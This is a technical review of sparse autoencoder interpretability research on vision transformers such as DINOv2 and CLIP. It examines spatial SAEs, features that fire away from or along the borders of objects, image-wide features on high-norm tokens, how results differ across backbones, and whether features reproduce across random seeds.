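At equal reconstruction quality, the spatial sparse autoencoder does better in some pairs and worse in others, and it always needs several times as many active features. It therefore offers little or no benefit to someone who wants to explain two thirds of the variance.

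The spatial SAE's advantage is at lower R². The plain top-k SAE's F1 levels off at around 58 as the budget shrinks, rising by only half a point between 16 features and 8. Cutting the budget further would lower its R² to the spatial SAE's level but probably wouldn't raise its F1 to 65. The spatial SAE finds features that match whole objects better than any the plain SAE found at the budgets tested, but it leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

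### Where the lost variance lies

The missing variance is a real loss of information about ordinary patches, because this DINOv2 has registers and Delisle and Tan found that high-norm tokens barely distort R² in networks that have them.

To find out what kind of variance the spatial SAE missed, Mencattini and colleagues separated the tokens by spatial frequency, where low frequencies are patterns that vary slowly across the grid and high frequencies are the finest patterns. The plain SAE's R² was higher than the spatial SAE's by 0.11 at the lowest frequencies and 0.37 at the highest. The spatial SAE therefore loses mainly detail that distinguishes a patch from its neighbours, as expected, since only two of its 16 active features depend on the patch itself.

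The spatial SAE evidently reconstructs broad structure less well too, although the researchers describe the loss as concentrated at high frequencies, "where concepts do not live". For the top-k SAE, the overall difference in R² is 0.18, which is closer to the low-frequency difference of 0.11 than to the high-frequency difference of 0.37, so most of the variance must be at the lower frequencies. If there were only two bands, the low band would hold 73% of the variance and account for 45% of the loss, but the true distribution is more gradual.

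In exchange, its features have more natural spatial scales. Its codes came much closer to the frequencies of the hand-drawn outlines, on both collections and for all four SAE types. The researchers also gave each feature a frequency of its own:

frequency = roughness of the map ÷ (κ × sum of squared deviations from the map's mean)

On the strip of four patches, the map 1,1,0,0 has a frequency of 0.29 and 1,0,1,0 has a frequency of 0.88. Unlike plain roughness, frequency stays the same if the activations double. The spatial SAE's features formed a low-frequency group and a high-frequency group. Most of the plain SAE's features had higher frequencies, and it had no comparable low-frequency group.

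Some of the lost variance may simply be due to weak activations. The spatial terms penalise strength as well as pattern, much as the ordinary sparsity penalty shrinks every active feature. With the weights used for the top-k SAE, a local feature that fires on a single patch minimises about

(a₀ − a)² + 2.2a²

where a is its strength and a₀ is the strength that would reconstruct the patch best. The minimum is at a = a₀/3.2, less than a third of the best value, and leaves almost half of that feature's contribution unexplained. Refitting the strengths after training could recover this part of R² without moving a single active patch on the map.

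### Whether the network needs the detail

A low R² would matter little if the network didn't use the missing detail. It also doesn't show that the features are worse. In tests of vision SAEs, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that most of the usual measures of reconstruction and interpretability were at best moderately correlated with one another.

*Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that much of the fine variation in DeiT-III, a supervised classifier, is unnecessary for naming the object. The paper traced the three main directions of the final patch tokens back through the layers. In the original DINO, high frequencies declined over the early layers. In DeiT-III, the feed-forward networks in the middle layers added them. Briefly retraining DeiT-III's feed-forward networks and classification head with a penalty on rising frequencies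 raised the share of the best head's attention inside the object's bounding box from 66% to 86% at the last layer, and classification accuracy remained competitive.

*OVS-DINO* (2026) also finds that high frequencies fade with depth in DINO, but treats this as a weakness, because they carry fine detail and DINO-based segmentation struggles to draw precise boundaries in crowded scenes. A segmentation readout may need the very detail that a classifier can discard. Neither study examined which variance the spatial SAE loses on DINOv2.

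The share of variance that an SAE reconstruction misses poorly predicts how much it harms the model's performance. Joseph and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured the model's loss. At the feed-forward output of the first layer, a reconstruction that missed 10.8% of the variance raised the loss by 0.09. One layer later, one that missed 9.3% raised it by 0.48. In a vision-language model, *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced all the image tokens at one layer with reconstructions, and accuracy on questions about images fell only slightly.

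Mencattini and colleagues report no such test. Their SAE reads DINOv2's final layer, so no later layers depend on its output, and only readouts could reveal the damage. One could train a segmentation readout on the original tokens, then run it on the plain and spatial reconstructions of the same photographs. If it outlined objects equally well from both, the extra 18 points of R² would be irrelevant to segmentation. If it missed boundaries and small objects only in the spatial version, the plain SAE's untidy maps would contain information that the readout uses.

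One could use the same readout to test the filled holes. Stevens and colleagues suppressed the label "grass" by turning a feature down throughout an image. One could instead turn the smooth grass feature down only on the patches that the plain SAE missed. If those patches lost the label "grass" and a matched random edit had no such effect, the feature's activity there would correspond to something the readout uses, and the holes in the plain map would be artifacts of its dictionary.

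## Features that fire away from the object they signal

Filling a hole in a feature's map is an improvement only if the feature should be active there. Mencattini and colleagues treat holes inside objects as SAE errors, but a hole may be correct for some features in Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary. In a photograph of a rabbit, one such feature fires on most patches around the animal but on none that show it. The feature stops firing when a mask hides the rabbit, so it isn't simply a background feature. Fel and colleagues call features like this "Elsewhere" features and interpret them as "not the object, but the object exists".

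### Importance for a classifier

Elsewhere features are among the three most important features for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat. Fel and colleagues measured importance for a linear readout. If w holds the readout's weights for "rabbit" and dⱼ is the dictionary vector of feature j, the SAE's reconstruction splits the score into one contribution per feature:

w · x ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + zₙ(w · dₙ)

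The importance of a feature is its average contribution:

importance of feature j = (average of zⱼ) × (w · dⱼ)

Because the readout is linear, silencing the feature lowers the class score by exactly this amount on average.

Averaging over all tokens favours features that fire on a large part of the image. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of 256 patches. A fur feature fires on them at strength 3, and its vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the class weights, so its importance is 3 × 40/256 × 0.5 = 0.23. An Elsewhere feature fires on the other 216 patches at strength 1, with a dot product of 0.3. The Elsewhere feature is weaker and less closely aligned with the class, but its importance is slightly higher, at 1 × 216/256 × 0.3 = 0.25.

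This is a fair measure of what the classifier uses, since the classifier's input is the class token and the average of the patch tokens. But averaging discards position. If the Elsewhere feature also fired on the 40 rabbit patches, its importance would rise to 0.30, and the classifier would have more evidence of a rabbit. The classifier therefore uses the feature but does not benefit from its absence on the rabbit patches.

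The score also doesn't measure whether a feature helps distinguish classes. A feature that adds the same amount to "rabbit" and "fox" can be important for both without affecting which one the model ranks higher. Fel and colleagues describe the pattern as common across ImageNet classes but don't give a count.

### Masking the object

To find out what makes an Elsewhere feature fire, Fel and colleagues used an existing method called RISE. It hides random parts of the image, runs each masked version through the network and the SAE, and records the feature's activation. The score of location i is the average activation over the versions in which i stayed visible:

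score of i = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

Here x is the image, m is a random mask of zeros and ones, and f is the feature's activation. Suppose the masks hide the rabbit half the time, and f is 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise. A location on the rabbit then scores 1, while a location on the lawn scores 0.5 because the rabbit is visible in only half of the masked images that show that location.

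Each explanation used 8,000 masked versions. In the examples, the highest scores fell on the animal, where the feature itself was silent.

The dictionary is unlikely to be the cause of this result. The SAE encodes each patch from its own token, so when hiding the rabbit changes the feature's activation on an unchanged patch of lawn, the network must have changed that patch's token. Training the SAE differently might alter which feature responds to the change, but the lawn tokens would still depend on the rabbit.

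### Class information in background patches

Experiments without SAEs also find information about the object in background tokens. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, looked for the patch whose token was most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay inside the object's bounding box. For convolutional networks, which have no class token, they used the average over all locations instead. The table gives the share of images in which the patch was inside the box:

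| Training | Vision transformer | With registers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 42.7% | 41.5% | 68.4% |
| DINO | 45.3% | not tested | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 39.8% | 37.6% | 53.9% |

Registers don't raise these percentages, so high-norm tokens can't be the main reason. Elsewhere features have been found in a DINOv2 model with registers, which fits this conclusion.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Hiding the half with the highest similarity scores didn't reduce a supervised classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, but hiding the lowest-scoring 70% cut it by up to 60%. The classifier therefore didn't need the pixels of the high-scoring patches to recognise the object, even though those patches' tokens resembled the network's summary of the image. The information in those tokens presumably came from other patches.

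Self-attention is the most obvious way for information about an object to reach patches outside it. When Shi and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with attention restricted to small windows in every layer, the share of top-scoring patches inside the object's bounding box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Patches can also copy information from the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, blocked that path in the large DINOv2 and reduced the average norm of its outlier tokens by 76%. Blocking the same path in the model with registers would show whether Elsewhere features also depend on it.

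*Object Context Leaves a Halo* found that objects influence background tokens mainly within 16 pixels. This does not rule out an effect across the whole background, because the study compared nearby background with distant background, and a signal that reaches every background patch equally would cancel out. The halo also faded towards the output, whereas Elsewhere features appear in the final tokens.

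### Whether the hole is real

The masking test shows that lawn tokens contain information about the rabbit. For this to be a true "elsewhere" signal, the rabbit's own tokens would also have to lack that information, and the test doesn't show that they do.

Shi and colleagues found that patches on the object tended to resemble the class token less than background patches did. This may mean that object patches hold less image-wide information, but the same pattern would appear if all patches held equal amounts. Suppose each token is the sum of an image-wide part of length 1 and a perpendicular local part, which has length 1 on the lawn and 2 on the more detailed rabbit. The token's cosine similarity to the image-wide part is then 0.71 on the lawn and 0.45 on the rabbit.

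Absorption could also produce the hole. This is an inference that no study has tested. Suppose the network adds a direction for "this image contains a rabbit" to every patch, including those on the rabbit:

lawn patch = rabbit present + grass

rabbit patch = rabbit present + fur

An SAE could learn a "rabbit fur" feature whose vector includes the "rabbit present" direction. A separate "rabbit present" feature would then be redundant on the animal and fire only around it. Masking the rabbit would still turn this feature off, so the masking test would still highlight the rabbit. The feature would look like an Elsewhere feature in every test described so far.

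Conditions here are unusually favorable to absorption. A patch that shows a rabbit always belongs to an image that contains one, so rabbit patches and rabbit images fully meet the condition in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, unlike dog heads and dogs. Absorption also frees one of the eight feature slots available to each token, which can then be used to represent something else.

Fel and colleagues allowed only weighted averages of real activations as dictionary vectors, which might make absorption even more likely. If every rabbit token contains the "rabbit present" direction, any average of rabbit tokens contains it too. An ordinary SAE could learn a vector for fur alone by subtracting the shared direction, but an average with positive weights can't subtract one token from another. A fur feature in this dictionary would therefore tend to include "rabbit present".

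A simpler possibility is the limit of k active features per patch. The rabbit's fur, ears and eyes may activate enough strong features to exclude a weak image-wide feature, which would remain active on plain lawn. If so, raising k when drawing the maps would make the feature reappear on the rabbit.

To test for absorption, a researcher could train a linear probe on lawn patches alone to tell photographs with a rabbit from those without one, then apply it to patches on rabbits. If the probe also detected a rabbit there, the "rabbit present" direction would extend across the animal, and the hole in the Elsewhere feature's activation map would come from the dictionary. If the probe's output were strongly negative on the rabbit, the network would be distinguishing "rabbit here" from "rabbit elsewhere", as Fel and colleagues propose. A quicker check is whether the rabbit features' dictionary vectors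 point partly along the Elsewhere vector, as absorption predicts.

### Use by the network's own layers

The importance scores come from readouts trained on DINOv2's final tokens, so they show that a classifier can use Elsewhere features, but not that DINOv2's own layers do. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about DINOv3's layers in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained one SAE on the patch tokens that enter the last layer and another on the class token that leaves it, then traced class-token features back to patch features.

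For a class-token feature with activation y, let g_p be the gradient of y with respect to patch token p, meaning how y responds to small changes in that token. The contribution of patch feature k is

σₖ = Σ_p |z_pk × (g_p · dₖ)|

where z_pk is the feature's strength on patch p and dₖ is its dictionary vector. A feature scores highly if it is active and if moving the tokens along its vector would change y.

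In one example from a collection of bird photographs, the highest-ranked patch feature was what Gu and colleagues call an Elsewhere feature. When they changed its strength and used a decoder to turn the edited tokens back into an image, the image changed substantially. The feature therefore appears to affect DINOv3's own class token, although a single example doesn't show how common this is.

However, when Gu and colleagues steered the class-token feature by editing only a few of the top-ranked patch features, many other class-token features changed too. The edits were more selective than directly following the gradient only when they combined about 32 patch features. Editing single features was also unreliable. When the resulting image was encoded again, patch features had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with 87.0% for class-token features.

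The last layer's attention, unlike an averaging classifier, can weight patches differently, so it could in principle use the Elsewhere feature's absence on the bird. Testing this would require activating the feature on the bird and measuring the effect on the class token, with a matched edit to the same number of background patches as a control.

### Features for outlines

Segmentation offers a clearer example of correct maps that look fragmented. Fel and colleagues calculated each feature's importance for a linear segmentation readout and found that the top 50 features all fire along object boundaries, including the edges of animal ears, towers and sea-urchin spines. These features ranked highly even though outlines cover few patches and the importance score averages over the whole image.

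A border feature does not fire inside the object because there is no border there. If an object fills a square of 8 by 8 patches, its outermost ring contains 28 of the 64 patches. A feature that fires on exactly this ring has an F1 of 0.61 for the object and a roughness of 56, compared with 1 and 32 for a feature that fires on the whole square. The ring feature would therefore be rated a poor map of the object on both measures, even though it marks the outline perfectly.

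Segmentation depends on where a feature fires in a way that classification doesn't. A segmentation readout labels each patch separately, so moving a border feature into the middle of the object would change the labels of some patches. The shape of the feature's map is therefore useful, and smoothing it away would probably do harm. The spatial SAE of Mencattini and colleagues loses fine detail, which may include such borders.

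The number of border features may still depend on the dictionary. The 100 most important segmentation features point in more similar directions than random features and span relatively few dimensions. When Fel and colleagues plotted the top 500 along their two main directions, the points formed an arc. This could be because the network represents borders by a continuous property, such as orientation, and the SAE covers that property in pieces. If so, the hollow shape of each map would be real, but the division of one outline among many features would be partly an artifact of the SAE.

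### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Features can also fire far from their causes in CLIP. Han and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of a large CLIP model, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. For each feature, they traced the activation back from the patch where it fired most strongly, through the SAE's encoder and the network, to the input image. This gives the feature's effective receptive field, a map of how much each input patch contributed to the activation.

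One feature, named "Despair", fired most strongly on a bare patch of floor. Its receptive field highlighted spilled pills, and the feature fired only when the picture also contained a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the activation map might have called it a floor feature. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but fired only when eyes and a nose were also present, so "roaring face" was a better description.

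Han and colleagues checked the receptive fields with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches in order of their estimated contribution, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. At every layer they report, this order restored the activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature fired most. The improvement was slight for features that fired near their causes, but it still appeared because tokens there also draw on their surroundings.

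To estimate how common the mismatch is, they inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Before layer 9 they found few non-local features, all of which fired only on the class token. The share of non-local features rose with depth and peaked at about 14% at layer 22. At these depths, non-local features tended to represent abstract or composite ideas, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

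Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective, and 100 features per layer is a small sample. Still, if the figure is roughly right, most features in the late layers fire near the evidence for them. Features that fire far from their evidence could then explain some stray activations in CLIP, but not the holes in ordinary features for grass or ceilings.

### Image-wide features in CLIP

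The "Despair" feature's floor patch resembles the plain background where high-norm tokens form. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows that many features with unstable maps in CLIP fire mainly on these tokens.

Ro and colleagues took two crops of the same photograph, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically. The overlapping patches contain identical pixels, so a feature that responds to local content should fire on the same patches in both crops. They measured the difference between the two activation maps with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. Their contextual dependency score divides this distance by the diagonal of the overlapping grid and averages it over the five images on which the feature fires most strongly.

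In the smallest model, the overlap is 13 by 13 patches and its diagonal is 18.4. A feature whose only active patch moves by five patches scores 5/18.4 = 0.27. Ro and colleagues classified features above 0.14 as image-wide in this model and used thresholds of 0.20 and 0.13 in the other two, based on gaps in the distribution of scores. They then removed each group of features from the tokens and trained new linear readouts:

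| | CLIP base | CLIP large | CLIP large, 336-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features classed as image-wide | 29% | 15% | 32% |
| Their activation on ordinary tokens | 1.7 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| Their activation on high-norm tokens | 83.5 | 171.6 | 173.7 |
| ImageNet accuracy, original tokens | 74.8% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy without image-wide features | 75.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| Accuracy without local features | 64.9% | 78.3% | 82.9% |
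| Segmentation IoU, original tokens | 25.9% | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| IoU without image-wide features | 26.0% | 26.4% | 24.0% |
| IoU without local features | 11.7% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The image-wide features produce stray activations on isolated patches, as the probes of high-norm tokens suggested. These activations come from the network, because the SAE encodes identical pixels differently only if the network gives them different tokens. Shifting the image by one patch can move the activations, so their location is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

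Removing image-wide features didn't reduce classification accuracy in any of the CLIP models, and it improved accuracy in every size of DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP 2 that Ro and colleagues tested. This doesn't necessarily mean that Elsewhere features are unimportant, because this score would probably count them as local. The score measures whether a feature's map is stable, and a map can be stable even if its cause is on the other side of the image. For example, an Elsewhere feature that fires on the whole lawn around a rabbit will fire on the same lawn patches after a one-patch shift, so its score will be close to zero.

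The removal tests also trained a new readout each time, so they show which information is sufficient for a task, not which features the original readout used. In the large CLIP model with 336-pixel images, removing either group raised accuracy, which suggests that the two groups contain overlapping information about the class.

### Which patches belong to one object

Elsewhere features, which fire away from the object they signal, would be more useful to a network that tracks which patches belong to the object. Li and colleagues trained a readout to judge whether two patches belong to the same object, and it was less accurate on other networks than on DINOv2. It reached 84.2% on a supervised classifier, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, not far above the 72.6% for always answering "different". Object binding, the grouping of patches into individual objects, therefore seems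 to depend on how a network was trained.

Whether a feature fires in the right places depends on the layer. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers of DINOv2 grouped similar surfaces, middle layers separated the individual objects, and late layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. A late-layer car feature that fires on all three cars may therefore accurately reflect what the network represents at that layer.

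The network appears to use the grouping. In the middle layers, patches of the same object attended to each other somewhat more. The correlations between attention and the readout's scores were 0.16 and 0.20 in two examples. Li and colleagues also isolated the part of each token that their readout used at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches. DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, and the IoU for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Unlike importance scores for an added classifier, the increase in training loss is evidence about the network itself. But shuffling an arbitrary part of the tokens might also hurt performance, so the experiment needs a random edit of the same size for comparison.

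The opposite test replaced this part of each token with its average over the object, using hand-drawn outlines. The IoU for individual objects rose to 37.0%. Averaging within an object can make tokens more useful, but the edit also gave the readout the correct outlines, so some improvement was likely.

Binding is weaker in large objects. Singal found that a similar readout correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more, mainly because patches in a large object can be farther apart. The readout linked parts to their wholes, such as a handle to its mug, as often as it linked patches within the whole. This suggests that a dictionary with separate features for a rabbit's ears and face, but none for the whole animal, misses a connection that the network represents.

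The weakness in large objects doesn't by itself explain why a feature for a ceiling or a lawn breaks up. Mencattini and colleagues trained linear probes that recognise many such classes from single tokens, so a network can represent two patches as grass without encoding whether they belong to the same lawn.

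## The same method on other backbones and with other random seeds

An activation map depends on both the network and the dictionary, so a fragmented map from one SAE on one network could be due to either. Researchers can separate the two by applying the same method to a different network, or by retraining the dictionary on the same network with a new random seed.

### Sixty SAEs on five backbones

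For their benchmark *ViSAEBench* (ICML 2026), Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers of the same size, which had learned from images in four different ways. They scored each SAE on seven measures, including a new one for the spatial coherence of its features. The choice of backbone explained over 90% of the variance on three measures and over 60% on five. The SAE's settings mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error.

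The masked autoencoder (MAE), a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, differed most from the other backbones. SAEs trained on MAE showed no spatial structure beyond chance in any configuration, while those trained on the other four backbones showed strong spatial structure. An ordinary SAE loss does not depend on where patches lie, so the structure in those four cases must come from the tokens.

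The percentages need careful interpretation because one unusual backbone can produce them. Suppose 12 SAEs on each of four backbones score 0.8 on average and 12 on the fifth score 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. The variance is then 0.078 between backbones and 0.0025 within them, so the backbone explains 97% of the total even though four of the five have the same average score. The share also depends on how widely the researchers varied the SAE's settings.

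A feature's map can also be much smoother than chance and still have many holes. Suppose a feature should fill the left half of a 16 by 16 grid but misses 26 of the 128 patches, about a fifth, at random. Counting only patches that share a side as neighbors, its roughness is about 88 on average, compared with about 231 if its 102 active patches were scattered over the whole grid. Strong spatial structure on four backbones is therefore compatible with the holes that Mencattini and colleagues found on DINOv2. Region coherence, another spatial measure, was also above zero for plain SAEs in their DINOv2 experiments.

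A backbone with random weights would be a useful addition to the five. Mannes found that neighbouring tokens resemble each other even in untrained networks, so SAEs on such a network might beat chance too. If they did, MAE's training would have removed structure that the untrained network had.

### Where the strongest activation falls

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same dictionary for every vision network instead of training a new one for each. The dictionary was an existing SAE for the text activations of Gemma 2, a language model, and they left both the SAE and Gemma 2 unchanged. For each vision network, they trained a linear layer that converts its patch tokens into inputs for Gemma 2, with an extra loss that penalizes tokens the text SAE reconstructs poorly.

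They then took the three most active features in each photograph, kept those whose text label matched an object in it, and checked whether the most active token lay inside the object's bounding box. It did 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA (a network that predicts the representations of hidden image regions) and 20.1% with CLIP.

The SAE was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain this gap. CLIP's low score also fits the image-wide features that Ro and colleagues found on its high-norm tokens. But Kravets and colleagues had to train the linear layer separately for each network, and CLIP's score improved noticeably with a larger Gemma model, so the vision network isn't the only influence on the score. The test also checks only one patch per feature, so it can detect a feature that peaks in the wrong place but not one that misses parts of an object. For example, a horse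 feature that fires on just three patches of the horse would pass.

*SPG* (2026) retrained the same SAE pipeline on four large backbones to find defects in photographs of products. In one of its two transfers between collections, the backbones all scored about 80 to 83 at recognising that an image contained a defect. They differed more in outlining the defect, where DINOv3 scored 89.1 and SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 81.8. The backbone seems to affect where the evidence of a defect lies more than whether the tokens contain it.

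Some of these differences are visible without a dictionary. When *RADIO1D* (2026) coloured patches by their first three principal components, DINOv3's colours followed structures such as fur and leaves. In SigLIP 2, three patches stood out at the same positions in every image, and they stored image-wide information. An SAE trained on SigLIP 2 would have to represent those patches, and its features could fire there regardless of what the image shows.

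### Smoothing CLIP's tokens before training

A researcher can also change the tokens and keep the rest of the network. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, wanted localised features from CLIP, whose local patch representations they describe as noisy. They used an existing method that averages each patch with others that DINO represents similarly:

x̃ₚ = Σ_q Aₚ_q x_q / Σ_q Aₚ_q

Here x_q is the CLIP vector of patch q, and A_pq is the similarity of patches p and q. A small convolutional layer learns to predict DINO's similarities from CLIP's tokens, so the finished system needs only one pass through CLIP. Wittenmayer and colleagues then trained a Matryoshka SAE on the smoothed vectors.

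The resulting features scored 44.5 for localisation on COCO-Stuff, compared with 19.5 and 34.6 for two earlier methods. They scored 0.465 on a measure of how consistently a feature responds across ImageNet images, while both earlier methods scored about 0.30.

Averaging helps because it removes the small differences that make features switch on and off between similar patches. So the fragmented maps of an ordinary SAE on CLIP may partly reflect real variation in CLIP's tokens.

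That variation doesn't seem to matter much for the tasks Wittenmayer and colleagues tried. Their model segmented images about as well as models without interpretable features, and its captions were similar to those from the original backbone. But they changed the tokens and the type of SAE at the same time, and any averaging over similar patches will make maps smoother. Training the same Matryoshka SAE on unsmoothed CLIP tokens would show how much the smoothing contributed.

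### Measures that favour a backbone

A difference between backbones can also come from the measure. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs on DINOv2 and VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, by measuring how similar the clips that activate the same feature are to each other. When similarity was computed from each backbone's own representations, VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 0.32 to 0.37. When it was computed from CLIP's representations, both scored about 0.68. VideoMAE probably represents all clips as rather similar, which would make almost any feature look consistent.

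*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) scores features without using the backbone's similarities. It trains SAEs on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, and uses a captioning model to describe each cell of a grid laid over the image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images and guesses what the feature represents. Given only this guess and the captions of ten other images, a language model then predicts the activation in every cell. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

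This score compares activations cell by cell, so it penalises holes in a feature's activation. Suppose a horse covers 40 of 256 cells, the model predicts equal activity on all 40, and the feature fires on 30 of them. The correlation for that image is 0.85 instead of 1. But the score would also penalise the Elsewhere features that Fel and colleagues found, since the caption of a bare patch of lawn doesn't mention the rabbit next to it.

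None of the standard measures in the study predicted this score. Gohil and colleagues similarly report that reconstruction error and how well an SAE preserves performance on other tasks diverge across backbones, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Which backbone appears to suit SAEs best can therefore depend on the measure. The measures themselves may also be unreliable. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a widely used benchmark for language-model SAEs and found that two of its measures shouldn't be used at all.

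### Poor computation or a poor fit

Even if the measure is sound, MAE's result has two possible explanations. MAE may not represent objects as coherent regions, or it may do so in a form that a sparse dictionary doesn't capture.

An SAE learns the features that most reduce its reconstruction error. Suppose the difference between grass and road accounts for 20% of the variance in one network's tokens and 2% in another's. A linear probe could separate grass from road in both, because it is trained on labels that distinguish them. An SAE that explains 70% of the variance could ignore the difference in the second network and use its features for texture or brightness. Its maps would then match the grass poorly, even though the network represents grass well.

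The object-binding study by Li, Salehi and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. Using a readout with no sparse dictionary, they could barely predict from MAE's tokens which patches belonged to the same object. But the tokens strongly encode position, so they do carry spatial information, and a different readout might recover more. Training linear probes for the ADE20K classes on all five backbones would be a good test. If the probes produced coherent maps from MAE's tokens and the SAEs didn't, the problem would be a poor fit between the tokens and the dictionary.

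### What a new seed can show

Keeping the network fixed avoids these problems. Suppose two features divide a plain wall, with the border between them after the third column of patches. If retraining the SAE with another seed moves the border to the fifth column, the network didn't determine its position, because the tokens are the same in both runs. If the border doesn't move, either the network or the shared training objective may have determined its position.

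This argument works only if the runs start from different dictionaries. Earlier experiments had found that the archetypal SAE, the type that Fel and colleagues built from averages of real activations for DINOv2, was very stable between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that all those runs began with the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training started.

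When each run on a small language model had its own random start, the average distance between a feature and its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary top-k SAEs. Agreement between runs of the DINOv2 dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its Elsewhere or border features would appear again from an independent start.

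### How much vision features change

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 with three seeds each, which changed both the starting dictionary and the order of the data. They paired the features of two runs one to one so that the paired vectors pointed as nearly the same way as possible. They report the average cosine between paired vectors and the average correlation between the paired features' activations across tokens. The scores here are averages over three dictionary sizes and three sparsity budgets:

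| SAE type | CLIP: direction | CLIP: activations | DINOv2: direction | DINOv2: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL (their own method) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

These values are well above chance. In a random dictionary of 12,288 vectors with 768 dimensions, the vector closest to a given one would have a cosine of only about 0.14. But in the largest ReLU dictionaries on CLIP, only about 4,000 of the 12,288 features had a close counterpart in the other runs. The Matryoshka SAE, which Wittenmayer and colleagues chose for its hierarchy of concepts, was the least reproducible type on both networks. Its features may be more stable on smoothed tokens, but nobody has tested this.

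ConSDL differs from an SAE mainly in how it finds the activations. An SAE computes them in one step, while ConSDL uses the current dictionary to search for the best sparse code for each token before updating the dictionary.

The encoder may also cause some holes. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues kept a trained top-k SAE's dictionary and replaced only the encoder's activations with optimised ones, which raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.86 to 0.95. Some of the original error therefore evidently came from the encoder, not the dictionary. Applying the same procedure to a trained vision SAE would show whether some holes close without any change to its features.

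However, a more reproducible dictionary doesn't necessarily have less fragmented features. A ReLU SAE had one feature for beer-related objects, while ConSDL had several, for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. One golden retriever feature in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Across four vision and language models, 45–55% of the reproducible features in small ConSDL dictionaries had at least two reproducible counterparts in large ones, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs. Divisions that recur are more likely to reflect real structure in the network, although every run shares ConSDL's objective, which penalises similar features that are active together.

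### Whether recurring features do the same thing

Two features can have the same vector and still fire on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what paired features do. Li removed a feature from every token at one layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the paired feature from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Five seeds gave 2,560 pairs in each setting:

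| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with similar encoder and decoder vectors | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Pass when several features may replace one | 13% | 43% | 72% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random dictionary vectors, so the matching procedure alone doesn't produce the agreement. Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 features on the same DINOv2 layer lowered the share of passing pairs from 70% to 41%, which suggests that the network determines the additional features less tightly. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might raise all these shares.

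The comparison also tells us something about maps. At the layer where the SAE reads its input, the error between the contributions of two paired features is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where r is the ratio of their overall strengths, c the cosine of their vectors, and ρ the cosine of their activations across all patches. Li found that a limit of 0.25 on this error predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs. Suppose two features have the same vector and each fires at strength 1 on 100 patches. Then r and c are 1, ρ is the share of patches they have in common, and the limit requires at least 88 common patches. Features that pass therefore tend to have nearly the same maps in both runs.

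The failures are harder to interpret. If one run had a feature for a whole wall and the other had separate features for its top and bottom, the two partial features together should reproduce the whole-wall feature. Li tested for this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, but only 41 to 62 more pairs passed in each setting. So whole features in one run rarely seem to correspond to a simple set of pieces in another.

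A feature would also fail this test if its border moved between runs. Suppose one run divides the wall into left and right halves and the other into top and bottom. The combination that best matches the left-half feature is half of "top" plus half of "bottom", which activates at half strength over the entire wall. Its error is 0.5, twice the limit. So a failure could mean either that the border moved or that the second run has no similar feature.

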